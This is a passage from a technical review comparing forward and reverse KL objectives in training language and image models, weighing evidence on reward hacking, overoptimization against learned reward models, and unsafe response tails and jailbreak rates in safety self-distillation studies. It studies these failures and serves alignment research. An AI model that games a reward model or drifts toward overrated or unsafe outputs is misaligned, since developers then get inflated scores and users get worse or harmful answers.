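*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the claim most clearly. It concerns diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. The paper says that reverse KL tends to match the dominant mode and neglect others, "which may lead to reward hacking". Its method, DMPO (a name that two unrelated methods also use), fits the reward-tilted distribution by forward KL. DMPO draws responses from a periodically refreshed copy of the current policy, so it lacks the protection of sampling from the base model. In principle, this makes it a good test of whether the direction of the KL divergence matters.

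Their experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems and puzzles. With responses of 256 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method solved 63.8% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 24.2% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method. On the MATH500 benchmark, the two figures were 38.2% and 38.0%. People want correct answers on tasks like these, so there is little gap between the reward and the true reward to exploit. The results show that the method can learn well, at least from some starting points, but they don't show whether it would resist a faulty reward model. From two other versions of the model, it reached only about 25% on Sudoku.

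Zhu, Guo and colleagues met a more relevant problem in training. Softmax weights are always positive, so every sampled response pushes its own probability up. In a large, varied group, the better responses push harder and the worse ones become less likely. If a small group happens to contain only bad responses, training promotes all of them at the expense of better ones that weren't sampled. When the researchers trained on Sudoku with a small batch, the model didn't improve until they subtracted a baseline from the weights, so that some responses pushed their own probability down. They describe two of their three baselines as roughly noise reduction. The third changes the objective by driving the policy away from a deliberately bad target, built with the reward's sign reversed. In practice, a forward-KL fit may need an explicit push against bad responses.

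FlowRL (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues) and its successor *GFlowRL* both use reverse KL, so their results can show at most whether matching a distribution works better than plain maximization. The main results are gains in accuracy and diversity. On mathematics problems, a language model rated the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5, giving GRPO 1.21, PPO 1.15, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. Greater diversity does not establish resistance to reward hacking, since a policy could hack the reward by flattering each user in a different way.

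It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from matching. FlowRL trains a small network to estimate log Z, the normalizer of the target. When the *GFlowRL* researchers replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They conclude that the normalization can't explain FlowRL's gains. That is fair, but the result is weaker evidence about matching than it seems. Adding a number that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged when the responses come from the current policy, so random numbers add noise without changing the target. This is only approximately true for FlowRL, because it scales by length and reuses older samples. A second test is stronger evidence that the gain may not come from matching. On an artificial target with three peaks, both versions were still producing nearly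 uniform samples after 500 steps, so neither had matched the distribution in the time that post-training usually allows. GFlowRL itself scored 40.9% against GRPO's 32.5%, but removing its limit on extreme updates lowered its score by 3.9 points, almost half of that lead.

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, which introduces the second method called DMPO, aims to approximate forward KL, but instead adds to the GRPO loss the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares within a group. The squared difference is bounded, whereas forward KL grows without limit as the policy's share for a response approaches zero. The paper uses a bounded term to keep gradients stable, but this removes the severe penalty for neglecting responses that the argument for mass-covering relies on.

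This loss also computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. For two responses of 500 tokens each, one share is e times the other only if their actual probabilities differ by a factor of e^500. Fully satisfying the loss would therefore produce an extremely concentrated policy. Training presumably stops well short of this, since the loss is only a term added to GRPO. The method raised solution quality on hard combinatorial problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. This is evidence of better exploration, but exact rules checked the solutions, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

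### The nearest thing to a hacking test

*TMPO*, the image-generation method, comes closest to measuring reward hacking. It calls reward maximization the root cause, and its experiments train on one reward while tracking others. One experiment trained on GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement, and tracked three scores from learned models of human preference that were not used in training. Flow-GRPO is a reward-maximizing method with a KL penalty.

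| | GenEval (training reward) | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.647 | 0.301 | 1.099 | 22.30 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.285 | 1.078 | 22.10 |
| TMPO | 0.949 | 0.306 | 1.159 | 22.90 |

Flow-GRPO and TMPO raised the training reward by about the same amount. Flow-GRPO lowered all three held-out scores relative to the starting model, while TMPO raised them. This is what we would expect if Flow-GRPO led to mild reward hacking and TMPO did not.

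The pattern was weaker with other rewards. After training on text rendering, Flow-GRPO again scored below the starting model on all three preference measures, but TMPO also fell slightly on one of them. After training on PickScore, both methods raised the two held-out scores by similar amounts and differed mainly in diversity. One might have expected the largest difference here, because PickScore is a learned and therefore fallible reward. The held-out judges are also learned models and may share PickScore's faults; human ratings would show whether they do.

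A more basic problem is that TMPO's update probably isn't a forward-KL update. The paper proves that the average of log(target share/policy share) within a group is a forward KL divergence if the average is weighted by the target. But the training loss averages over images drawn from the policy, holds each log-ratio fixed, and multiplies it by the gradient of the image's log-probability. Apart from the clipping and the normalization within groups, this is the gradient of reverse KL. TMPO and Flow-GRPO also have different target distributions, since TMPO's is only the exponentiated reward, without the base model. TMPO's tree-shaped sampling is a less likely cause of the difference in results, because replacing it with independent samples reduced PickScore and diversity only a little. The experiment gives some support to matching a distribution over maximizing a reward, but it can't show that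 forward KL caused the difference.

### The opposite argument

Others argue that mass-covering is the problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, show that Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for image models, approximately minimizes forward KL. They argue that this spreads the model over everything people might like and produces diluted images. Their method, the third called DMPO, minimizes reverse KL on the same kind of data. Ji and colleagues made a similar argument earlier for language models and proposed a reverse-KL method called EXO.

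In a two-dimensional test with preferred points in two clusters, Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while the reverse-KL method concentrated on the larger cluster. This is the expected contrast, and whether it is good or bad depends on whether the larger cluster should be that large. The researchers also trained image models on about 850,000 human preference pairs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reverse-KL model scored 0.54 on ImageReward, against 0.08 for Diffusion-DPO and −0.15 for the original model. In a study with 100 prompts, human raters also preferred its images to those of every competing method.

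Both the scores and the human ratings favored reverse KL. If seeking a single mode led directly to hacking, the scores might have risen while the ratings fell. But the two methods differed in more than the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse-KL loss uses soft labels, with 99% of the weight on the preferred image in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs, while Diffusion-DPO uses hard labels. Li and colleagues also selected the best version of the model they trained, but used a published model for Diffusion-DPO. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the ImageReward scores were much closer, 1.25 against 1.22. The direction should matter less for a more flexible model, although two training runs can't establish that this is why the gap shrank.

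Another possible reason no hacking appeared is that the method was trained on fixed pairs of images that people had compared, and it never searched its own output for images that a reward model overrates. Reverse KL may be much less dangerous without on-policy sampling.

### Overoptimization on fixed preference data

DPO also learns from fixed pairs, and its loss is the two-response, hard-label version of the softmax matching loss. If either a covering loss or fixed data were enough to prevent overoptimization, DPO should not overoptimize.

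It isn't, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the models moved away from the base model, their win rates rose and then fell, as they do in reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. With weak penalties, quality often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. A formula fitted earlier to reinforcement learning also described these curves well:

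R(d) = d(a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the win rate takes the place of the true reward.

IPO overoptimized less than the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization. Its squared loss targets a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so widening the gap past that margin increases the loss. With hard labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This suggests that part of DPO's overoptimization comes from the hard labels, and that this part would be smaller in a matching loss with soft weights.

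The rest of the problem comes from responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible responses. Annotators compared only the first two and preferred each once. If the base model gives all three equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them tiny equal shares and puts nearly all the probability on the third response, which nobody has rated. In their experiment in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

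This complicates the sampling explanation. If a hack never appears in the training data, training neither encourages nor discourages it. When the sampled responses lose probability, the way the network generalizes can happen to shift that probability onto a bad response. Whether to call the result reward hacking is partly a matter of definition, because DPO has no separate reward model whose score could rise while quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues say that the term is not well defined for these methods.

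Later work has found the same decline. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute it to drift away from the base model. They weight the training loss by an importance ratio that accounts for the base model's distribution, and cap the ratio to limit noise. This reduced overoptimization, most clearly when the penalty was weak. Their fix reweights the training responses but keeps the underlying loss, which again suggests that the data are a large part of the problem. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the failure can produce very long answers full of meaningless repetition. It traces this to the network's weights, where DPO makes neurons redundant, and finds that constraining the weights helps.

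*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) seems to report the opposite. PPO overoptimized severely in its experiments and did worse than DPO, which the paper says avoided the problem because it doesn't use a reward model during training. But the paper adds that DPO can overfit its data and favor responses unlike any in it. So the disagreement is mostly about what to call DPO's failures. PPO searches for responses that the reward model overrates, while DPO can drift toward responses that nobody has scored. The comparison doesn't show which KL direction is safer, because PPO and DPO also differ in where their training responses come from.

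## How mass-covering fits treat unsafe responses

The reward-tilted target already gives unsafe responses some probability, and a policy that fits the target imperfectly can give them more. How much more depends on how heavily the loss penalizes the excess and on whether training ever samples those responses.

### The cost of excess probability

Suppose the target gives unsafe responses to a prompt a total probability u, the policy gives them v, and the two distributions otherwise have the same proportions. If v is small and u is much smaller, then approximately

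forward KL ≈ v

reverse KL ≈ v · (log(v/u) − 1)

| Unsafe probability in the target | Unsafe probability in the policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.220 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00036 |

The first row repeats the figures from the earlier example of forward and reverse KL. In the second row, the target's unsafe probability is a million times smaller. Forward KL does not change, and reverse KL less than triples because it depends on that probability only through a logarithm. Even 0.082 nats averages only 0.0003 nats per token over a 256-token response, so a developer watching the training loss would probably not notice either penalty.

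Penalties this small can still affect which policy training selects if excess probability on unsafe responses improves the fit elsewhere. Suppose the target gives about 95% of its probability to cautious answers, 5% to frank but safe ones, and one part in a million to unsafe ones. The network cannot fully separate frankness from harm, so a fifth of its non-cautious answers are unsafe. Training can adjust only how often the network gives non-cautious answers.

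The best forward-KL fit answers frankly 5% of the time, which makes 1% of its responses unsafe. The best reverse-KL fit answers frankly about 1% of the time, which makes 0.2% of its responses unsafe. That is still about 2,000 times the target's unsafe share, and the fit gives frank, safe answers only 0.8% of the time, compared with 5% for the target.

If the target assigned unsafe answers exactly zero probability, the forward-KL fit would not change, and the reverse-KL fit would no longer produce frank answers. The target in Dymetman's small example likewise assigned invalid outputs zero probability, and most of the best forward-KL fit's output was invalid.

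The gap between forward and reverse KL depends on how badly the network confuses safe frank answers with unsafe ones. If only one in a thousand of its frank answers were unsafe, the two fits would be almost identical, and reverse KL would offer no useful protection. Both would give frank answers about 5% of the time and unsafe answers about 0.005% of the time, which is 50 times the target's rate.

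### How training moves an unsafe response

Training would reach these optima if it ran to completion. The gradients determine its path there, and they differ more than the losses do.

Minimizing forward KL amounts to weighted imitation. It pushes up every sampled response in proportion to its softmax weight, so an unsafe response loses probability only through normalization, when better responses get larger pushes.

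This example uses β = 1 and a group of four responses drawn from the base model. Three are safe and score 0, and one is unsafe and scores −3. The policy is still identical to the base model. The table gives the size of the push on each response's log-probability.

| Loss | Each safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted imitation | +0.33 | +0.016 |
| Softmax matching loss | +0.08 | −0.23 |
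| Reverse KL over the same group | +0.19 | −0.56 |

The softmax matching loss pushes each response by the difference between its target share of the group and its current share. The unsafe response should have 1.6% of the group and has 25%, so the loss pushes it down directly. The last row uses the gradient that Ji and colleagues derive for their reverse-KL method, EXO. With w_i for the target shares, q_i for the policy's shares and D for the KL divergence of q from w, the push on response i is

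q_i · (D − log(q_i/w_i))

This pushes the unsafe response down more than twice as hard as the matching loss does. But the formula multiplies everything by q_i, so a good response that the policy has almost stopped producing gets almost no push back up, whereas the matching loss pushes it up by nearly its full target share.

Weighted imitation performs worst on prompts where unsafe responses are common. Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, a refusal scores 3 points higher, and β is 0.5. Under the exact target, the compliance rate would be only 2.2%. But when responses are sampled in groups of four, 66% of the groups contain no refusal. The weights within each of those groups still add up to one, so training imitates compliance at full strength. A fully flexible policy trained this way complies about 66% of the time. Using groups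 of 16 reduces this to about 20%.

As the previous section described, small groups accidentally protect against rare overrated responses, but here the same shortage of samples preserves harmful behavior. The matching loss avoids this problem because it does not raise the probability of any response when all the responses in a group are equally bad.

Even with exact gradients, training removes the last part of the tail slowly. Suppose training could adjust every response's logit (its raw score before normalization) independently, and let v and u be the model's and the target's probabilities of an unsafe response. Forward KL then pushes that response's logit down by v − u, and reverse KL by v · (log(v/u) − KL). At v = 0.01 and u = 10⁻⁶, the pushes are 0.010 and 0.091. Both shrink as v does. Under plain gradient descent with forward KL, each tenfold cut in v takes about ten times as many steps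 as the one before, until v gets close to u. Reverse KL starts about nine times faster but slows down similarly. Real networks share weights across responses and use optimizers that rescale gradients, so their step counts will differ.

None of these losses acts directly on unsafe responses that are missing from the samples. Weighted imitation lowers their probability only by raising that of sampled responses. With the other two losses, the upward and downward pushes on sampled responses cancel within each group, so the logits of absent responses don't move. Their probability then depends on how the network generalizes, as with overrated responses that training never samples.

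### The tail in the EXO experiments

The best-known evidence that a forward-KL fit overestimates a language model's tail is a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues. It used models that are small and old by today's standards, but its comparison is unusually direct.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 large to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, given their opening words. The true reward was the log-odds that a text was positive, according to a classifier trained on film reviews. They trained policies either on pairs of completions that the classifier had ranked or on scores from a reward model learned from such pairs. For forward KL, they used DPO on the pairs and the softmax matching loss on the scores. For reverse KL, they used EXO in both cases.

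They then plotted true reward against divergence from the base model for checkpoints saved during training, using four completions for each of 512 test prompts. At the same divergence, EXO reached a higher reward in both settings. The matching loss with four responses per prompt did better than DPO on pairs, but it got worse with eight. EXO's curves began to converge between four and eight responses.

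A larger group brings the matching loss closer to true forward KL, so Ji and colleagues take the decline as a sign that forward KL itself spreads probability too widely. They may be right, but the decline could also come from the optimization. They tried only two group sizes, on one task and at one learning rate, and Chen and colleagues showed that a flexible enough policy has the same optimum at both sizes.

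A density plot shows the tail for a single prompt, the opening of a review of a hit Fox film. The researchers drew 256 completions from the base model and sorted them by their log-probability under that model. They then estimated how much the ideal policy and two policies trained on preference pairs, EXO and DPO, raised or lowered the probability of each region relative to the base model. The EXO policy followed the ideal closely where base probability was high, while the DPO policy gave too much probability to completions with low base probability. Plots for other test prompts looked similar.

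The plot supports the claim about forward KL but provides little evidence about safety, because a low base probability does not make a response unsafe. Each added token lowers a text's total log-probability, so the low end may consist largely of long reviews. Unsafe responses can also be very likely when the prompt is harmful.

The sample of 256 responses is also too small to reach a rare tail. If a group of responses has a combined probability of one in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that none of them will appear in the sample. The part of the plot labeled a long tail is the less likely part of ordinary output.

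A further complication lies in the loss. The theorem linking DPO's general form to forward KL concerns a blend of the trained policy and the base model, and the two coincide only when a scaling parameter equals one. In the film-review experiment the parameter was 0.1, which makes the blend proportional to

π_θ^0.1 · π_ref^0.9

A tenfold excess of probability in the policy people would use raises this product by only 26%, so the loss responds weakly to that excess. EXO used the same setting, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but it does not cleanly test fitting the policy itself by forward KL.

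Ji and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat the ones human annotators had preferred, as judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4 on 100 posts.

| Method | KL direction | Win rate by reward model | Win rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | Forward | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| EXO on pairs | Reverse | 60.1% | 55.0% |
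| Matching loss on scores | Forward | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| EXO on scores | Reverse | 76.4% | 64.0% |
| PPO | Reverse | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 samples | None | 75.8% | 60.0% |

The reverse-KL policies wrote much better summaries. This fits the idea that forward KL assigns probability to mediocre text, although mediocre summaries are not dangerous.

EXO's win rate on scores drops by 12 points when GPT-4 replaces the reward model as judge, while the matching loss's does not. This would be expected if EXO, the mode-seeking method, exploited the reward model more. Ji and colleagues noticed some over-optimization in their experiments, and they write that an accurate reward model matters more for mode-seeking objectives. In a dialogue task, though, the matching loss's win rate dropped further, from 81.3% to 49.0%, than EXO's, which went from 87.2% to 60.0%. The summaries alone are therefore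 weak evidence that the direction matters for hacking.

The study assessed safety only in a test of instruction following, where human raters considered it along with correctness, fluency, helpfulness and adherence to the instruction. They gave one overall verdict per comparison, so there is no separate result for safety.

### Three tests with a safer teacher

Three 2026 studies compared KL directions on safety benchmarks, all using self-distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives extra instructions or information to make it behave more safely. The copy being trained, called the student, receives only the user's prompt. The student generates a response, and at each token, training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. If this works, the student behaves as if it had the extra instructions or information.

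*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instructs the teacher to refuse harmful prompts and help with benign ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to extend a model's English safeguards to other languages. The teacher is also given the harmful request in English and reasons in English, while the student is given it only in another language, such as Bengali. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also instructs the teacher to refuse, but trains only on the roughly 2% of tokens where the choice between refusing and complying seems to be made.

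| | Fu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Composite safety score, higher is better | Attack success on MultiJail with Qwen-3-8B, lower is better | Average rate of defended attacks, higher is better |
| Forward KL | 88.80 | 12.79% | Best |
| Reverse KL | 88.48 | 10.04% | Worse than forward |
| Mixture of the two | 88.18 | 10.85% (Jensen–Shannon) | Worse than forward (Jensen–Shannon) |

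The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. The studies disagree about which direction is safer, partly because their details differ.

Fu and colleagues combine three benchmarks of harmful responses and two of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) into a composite score. Their student model was Qwen3-0.6B.

| Loss | Average harmful rate | Average over-refusal rate |
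|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Reverse KL | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% |

Forward KL gave the fewest harmful responses and the most needless refusals. It has the best composite score only because that score includes three harm benchmarks and two over-refusal benchmarks. If harm and over-refusal had equal weight, the three losses would be within 0.13 points of each other, with the mixture slightly ahead. The researchers chose the mixture for their main experiments because users notice needless refusals most.

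However, the half-and-half loss falls outside the range of its two component losses on both measures, though one would expect it to fall between them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the variation between runs may well be as large as the effect of the KL direction.

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of KL divergence. In a separate experiment on the same model, Fu and colleagues compared refusal instructions of different strengths. A weak instruction changed the teacher's response from unsafe to safe on 11% of harmful prompts, and the trained student had a composite score of about 64. With an instruction that did so on 77.5% of harmful prompts, the student scored about 84. The best and worst KL choices differed by only 0.6 points.

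Qin and colleagues found that reverse KL performed best on both models and both benchmarks they tested. With LLaMA-3-8B, attack success on MultiJail was 2.03% for reverse KL and 2.67% for forward KL, a difference of about 20 responses out of 3,150. The gap was wider on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 1.78% for reverse KL and 3.84% for forward KL.

The study's measure of attack success, however, also counts invalid responses (those that are irrelevant or don't form a natural sentence). With Qwen-3-8B and reverse KL, 61% of responses to the Swahili prompts were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. Invalid Swahili responses alone therefore account for 6.1 of the 10.04 points in the ten-language average. The study does not split the forward-KL result this way, so some or all of forward KL's extra 2.75 points could be invalid responses. That would be a mass-covering effect of a sort, since a broad policy produces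 more invalid responses, but it would not show that forward KL makes a model more dangerous.

In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, forward KL did best on both average safety and average reasoning, ahead of reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and a loss that used only the tokens the student had sampled. In describing this comparison, they don't mention over-refusal, which Fu and colleagues found to be forward KL's main drawback. The omission matters because the training objective covers only harmful prompts, with a teacher that refuses them. On Qwen3-14B, Liu and colleagues' main method raised the average over-refusal rate from 1.6% to 6.6% and the share of attacks defended from 79.6% to 99.2%.

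### Why a safer teacher changes the result

Good results for forward KL in these studies do not resolve the concern about reward-tilted targets, because the studies used a different kind of target. A reward-tilted target keeps every unsafe response the base model could produce, at a lower probability. A teacher instructed to refuse puts most of its probability on refusals when the prompt is harmful, so a model that covers this target learns mostly safe responses, and any part it misses is likely to be refusals.

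This matters most when the student starts out unsafe. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to 83% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of the three harm benchmarks, so its unsafe responses were too common to count as a tail. Suppose the teacher begins its answer with a refusal 99% of the time and the student does so 1% of the time. Forward KL pushes the refusal's logit up by 0.98, while reverse KL pushes it up by 0.09 because its gradient scales with the student's probability of refusing.

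Forward KL heavily penalizes a student that gives refusals too little probability, and harmful responses lose probability because refusals gain it. Fu and colleagues attribute forward KL's lower harm rates to "more aggressive suppression of harmful mass", but this mechanism is closer to the opposite. Once the student refuses 99% of the time, the penalty is 0.010 nats whether the teacher never complies or complies one time in a million.

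"Forward KL" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate. In these studies the student writes the responses, and forward KL applies only to the choice of each next token, whereas a forward KL between whole responses would average over responses written by the teacher. The loss is mass-covering on the prefixes the student generates, but it does nothing to restore continuations of prefixes the student never generates. This is a mild limitation for refusals, because the decision to refuse often comes in the first few tokens, which are part of every response the student writes.

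Self-distillation can still leave an unsafe tail, because the teacher has information that the student lacks. In Fu and colleagues' method, the teacher's instructions reveal whether a prompt is harmful, while the student has to infer it. Suppose 80% of a set of prompts are harmful, but the student cannot tell which. The teacher refuses 99.9% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the benign ones.

The best forward-KL fit averages the teacher's probabilities, so the student complies with 20% of these prompts, including harmful ones. The best reverse-KL fit averages the log-odds, so the student complies with 1.6%. If 80% of the prompts were benign instead, the student would needlessly refuse 20% of the benign prompts under forward KL and 1.6% under reverse KL. The excess probability is the same effect described at the start of the section, but here it comes from missing information rather than a limited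 network.

A benchmark could easily miss this difference. Fu and colleagues measured harm and over-refusal with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, both students in the example would refuse every prompt in the mostly harmful set, giving each a harmful rate of zero. In actual use, where models usually sample their responses, one would comply about 13 times as often as the other.

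All three ablations report average rates over many prompts, whereas a tail probability is the chance of an unsafe response to one prompt over many samples. The average can be low even when most harmful requests remain open to some attack. When Fu and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B model trained with their default mixture, jailbreak templates written by people succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful behaviors tested. The 61.6% figure still doesn't measure the tail, because it comes from varying the prompt. Estimating the tail would require drawing many responses to the same prompt from students trained with each KL direction, and none of the three ablations reports doing this.

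## Forward KL as a penalty toward the base model

Some methods described as mass-covering maximize the reward model's score as usual and change only the penalty for leaving the base model, from KL(π‖π_ref) to KL(π_ref‖π). They do not fit the reward-tilted distribution by forward KL, so training has a different target even if the policy can represent any distribution.

### The optimum under a forward penalty

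The new objective is

E_π[r] − β · KL(π_ref‖π)

Raising π(y) slightly changes this objective at a rate of r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum the rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would still help. Calling the common rate λ and solving for π gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ lies above the highest score and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. In the reward-tilted distribution the score sits in an exponent. Here it sits in a denominator, so a low score shrinks a response only in inverse proportion to its distance from λ.

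In the earlier example, the base model gives an ordinary response 98.9% of the time, an overrated one 0.1% and an unsafe one 1%, with scores of 0, +3 and −3. The table compares the share of unsafe responses that remains under each penalty, with β set separately for each so that both leave the same share of overrated responses.

| Overrated share | Unsafe share, reverse penalty | Unsafe share, forward penalty |
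|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 0.37% (β = 3) | 0.61% (β ≈ 4.75) |
| 2.0% | 0.05% (β = 1) | 0.51% (β ≈ 3.11) |
| 29% | 0.002% (β = 0.5) | 0.36% (β ≈ 2.15) |
| 95.7% | 0.000002% (β = 0.3) | 0.022% (β ≈ 0.13) |

In the second row, λ is about 3.16. The overrated response's lead of 3 points multiplies its odds against the ordinary one by λ/(λ − 3), or about 20. The unsafe response's deficit of 3 points divides its odds by only (λ + 3)/λ, which is less than 2. Under the reverse penalty, both factors are about 20. A forward penalty therefore makes the policy much more sensitive to reward differences among the best-scoring responses, where a faulty reward model does the most damage, than to differences among the worst.

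Even with the best β, the forward penalty does worse than the reverse penalty in this example. With true rewards of 0, −1 and −3, the base model averages −0.031. The best reverse penalty improves this to −0.011, and the best forward penalty, near β = 4.4, improves it to −0.021.

Neither penalty corrects a wrong ranking by the reward model. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning for image models, traces reward hacking to pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. If the base model assigns two such outputs equal probability, the optimal policy under either penalty gives the worse one more probability.

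### Rarity can stop protecting

Under the reverse penalty, a low base probability protects somewhat against an overrated response. Under a forward penalty it may not protect at all. Since λ cannot fall below the highest score, there is a ceiling on the total probability of all the other responses. At β = 2 the ordinary and unsafe responses together can have at most

2 · (0.989/3 + 0.01/6) ≈ 66%

and the overrated response has to take the rest. It gets about 34% whether its base probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. Under the reverse penalty at β = 0.5, the same change in base probability would cut its share from 29% to 0.04%.

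*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025, preprint) derives the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty. This policy may give positive probability to a response the base model can never produce, if that response scores higher than everything the base model can produce. The penalty is an average over the base model's own responses, so it discourages dropping them but not adding new ones.

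These are properties of the optimum. In training, the difference between the penalties appears only once the policy samples such a response.

### A concentrated target and a different gradient

A forward penalty does not guarantee broad coverage either. In the first example, with dull, good and excellent responses, a forward penalty at β = 0.25 puts 85% of the probability on the excellent response, compared with 91% under the reverse penalty. Most of the remaining probability goes to the worst response, with 9% on the dull one and 6% on the good one.

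GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the usual settings are extreme. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a score difference of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the base model makes one about 10^43 times more likely than the other under the reverse penalty. If those are the only two responses, the forward penalty gives odds of about 200 to one, which is far milder but still a concentrated target. When two responses have equal scores, both penalties preserve their relative probabilities from the base model.

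They also prove that following the gradient of a forward-penalized objective is not the same as fitting any fixed distribution by forward KL. The gradient has two parts. One is ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, and the other is supervised training on responses drawn from the base model. For the sum to be a forward-KL gradient toward some target h, that target would have to be, up to scale,

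h(y) = β · π_ref(y) + (r(y) − c) · π(y)

for a constant c. This contains the policy itself, so the supposed target would move with every training step. Intuitions about mass-covering fits don't carry over automatically.

A method's label doesn't reliably show which penalty it uses. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have acquired a forward penalty by accident. For each token the policy samples, its loss includes ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. The average of this quantity is the reverse KL. But training differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, so on fresh samples the average gradient equals the gradient of the forward KL between next-token distributions. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight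 each variant so that training follows the intended gradient.

Even then, the coverage is weaker because GRPO relies on the policy's own samples. If the policy has almost stopped producing a token, the penalty pushes very strongly to restore it when it is sampled, but a short training run may never sample it.

### Rescaling the reward

If the target is the problem, one can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a score threshold τ for "good" responses and pick as an anchor z the good response that the base model finds most likely. They then replace the score of every good response with

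r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly offsets a response's rarity, so all the good responses end up equally likely under the reverse KL penalty. Responses below the threshold keep their scores. In practice, the algorithm adjusts scores within each sampled batch.

In a test with a known answer, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. With the ordinary reverse KL penalty, all but one run settled on a single number. With the rescaled reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The rescaling also improved diversity without reducing correctness when the researchers used a forward KL penalty.

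A second experiment is more relevant to reward hacking because it used one learned reward model for training and another for evaluation. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative question answering.

| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 |
| Rescaled, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 |
| Rescaled, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 |

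RLOO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the rescaled versions build on a similar one. The rescaled versions scored slightly lower than RLOO on the training reward and higher on the held-out reward, which is consistent with their exploiting the training reward less. The held-out scores have standard errors of about 0.1, so the gap between the forward version and RLOO is about two standard errors, and the gap between the forward and reverse versions is about one. This is some evidence that the rescaling helps, but very little evidence that the direction of the penalty matters.

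The rule's effect on an overrated response depends on the threshold. If τ = 0 in the three-response example, the ordinary response serves as the anchor and the overrated one also counts as good. The two then become equally likely at every β, because the rule removes both the advantage of an inflated score and the disadvantage of being rare. This raises the overrated response's share from 2% to 50% at β = 1, but lowers it from 95.7% to 50% at β = 0.3.

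The second effect may well matter more in practice. The rule gives each response above the threshold the same probability, so if a hundred overrated responses and one ordinary response clear it, the overrated ones together get 99% of the probability. An unsafe response that the reward model correctly scores below the threshold gets no bonus and stays suppressed. But the rule promotes any unsafe response mistakenly scored above the threshold, no matter how rarely the base model would have produced it.

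### Comparing penalties in practice

An early comparison used preference pairs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out the version of DPO that corresponds to each of several penalties. Write u for a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base model. The forward-KL version minimizes

−log σ(β/u_rejected − β/u_preferred)

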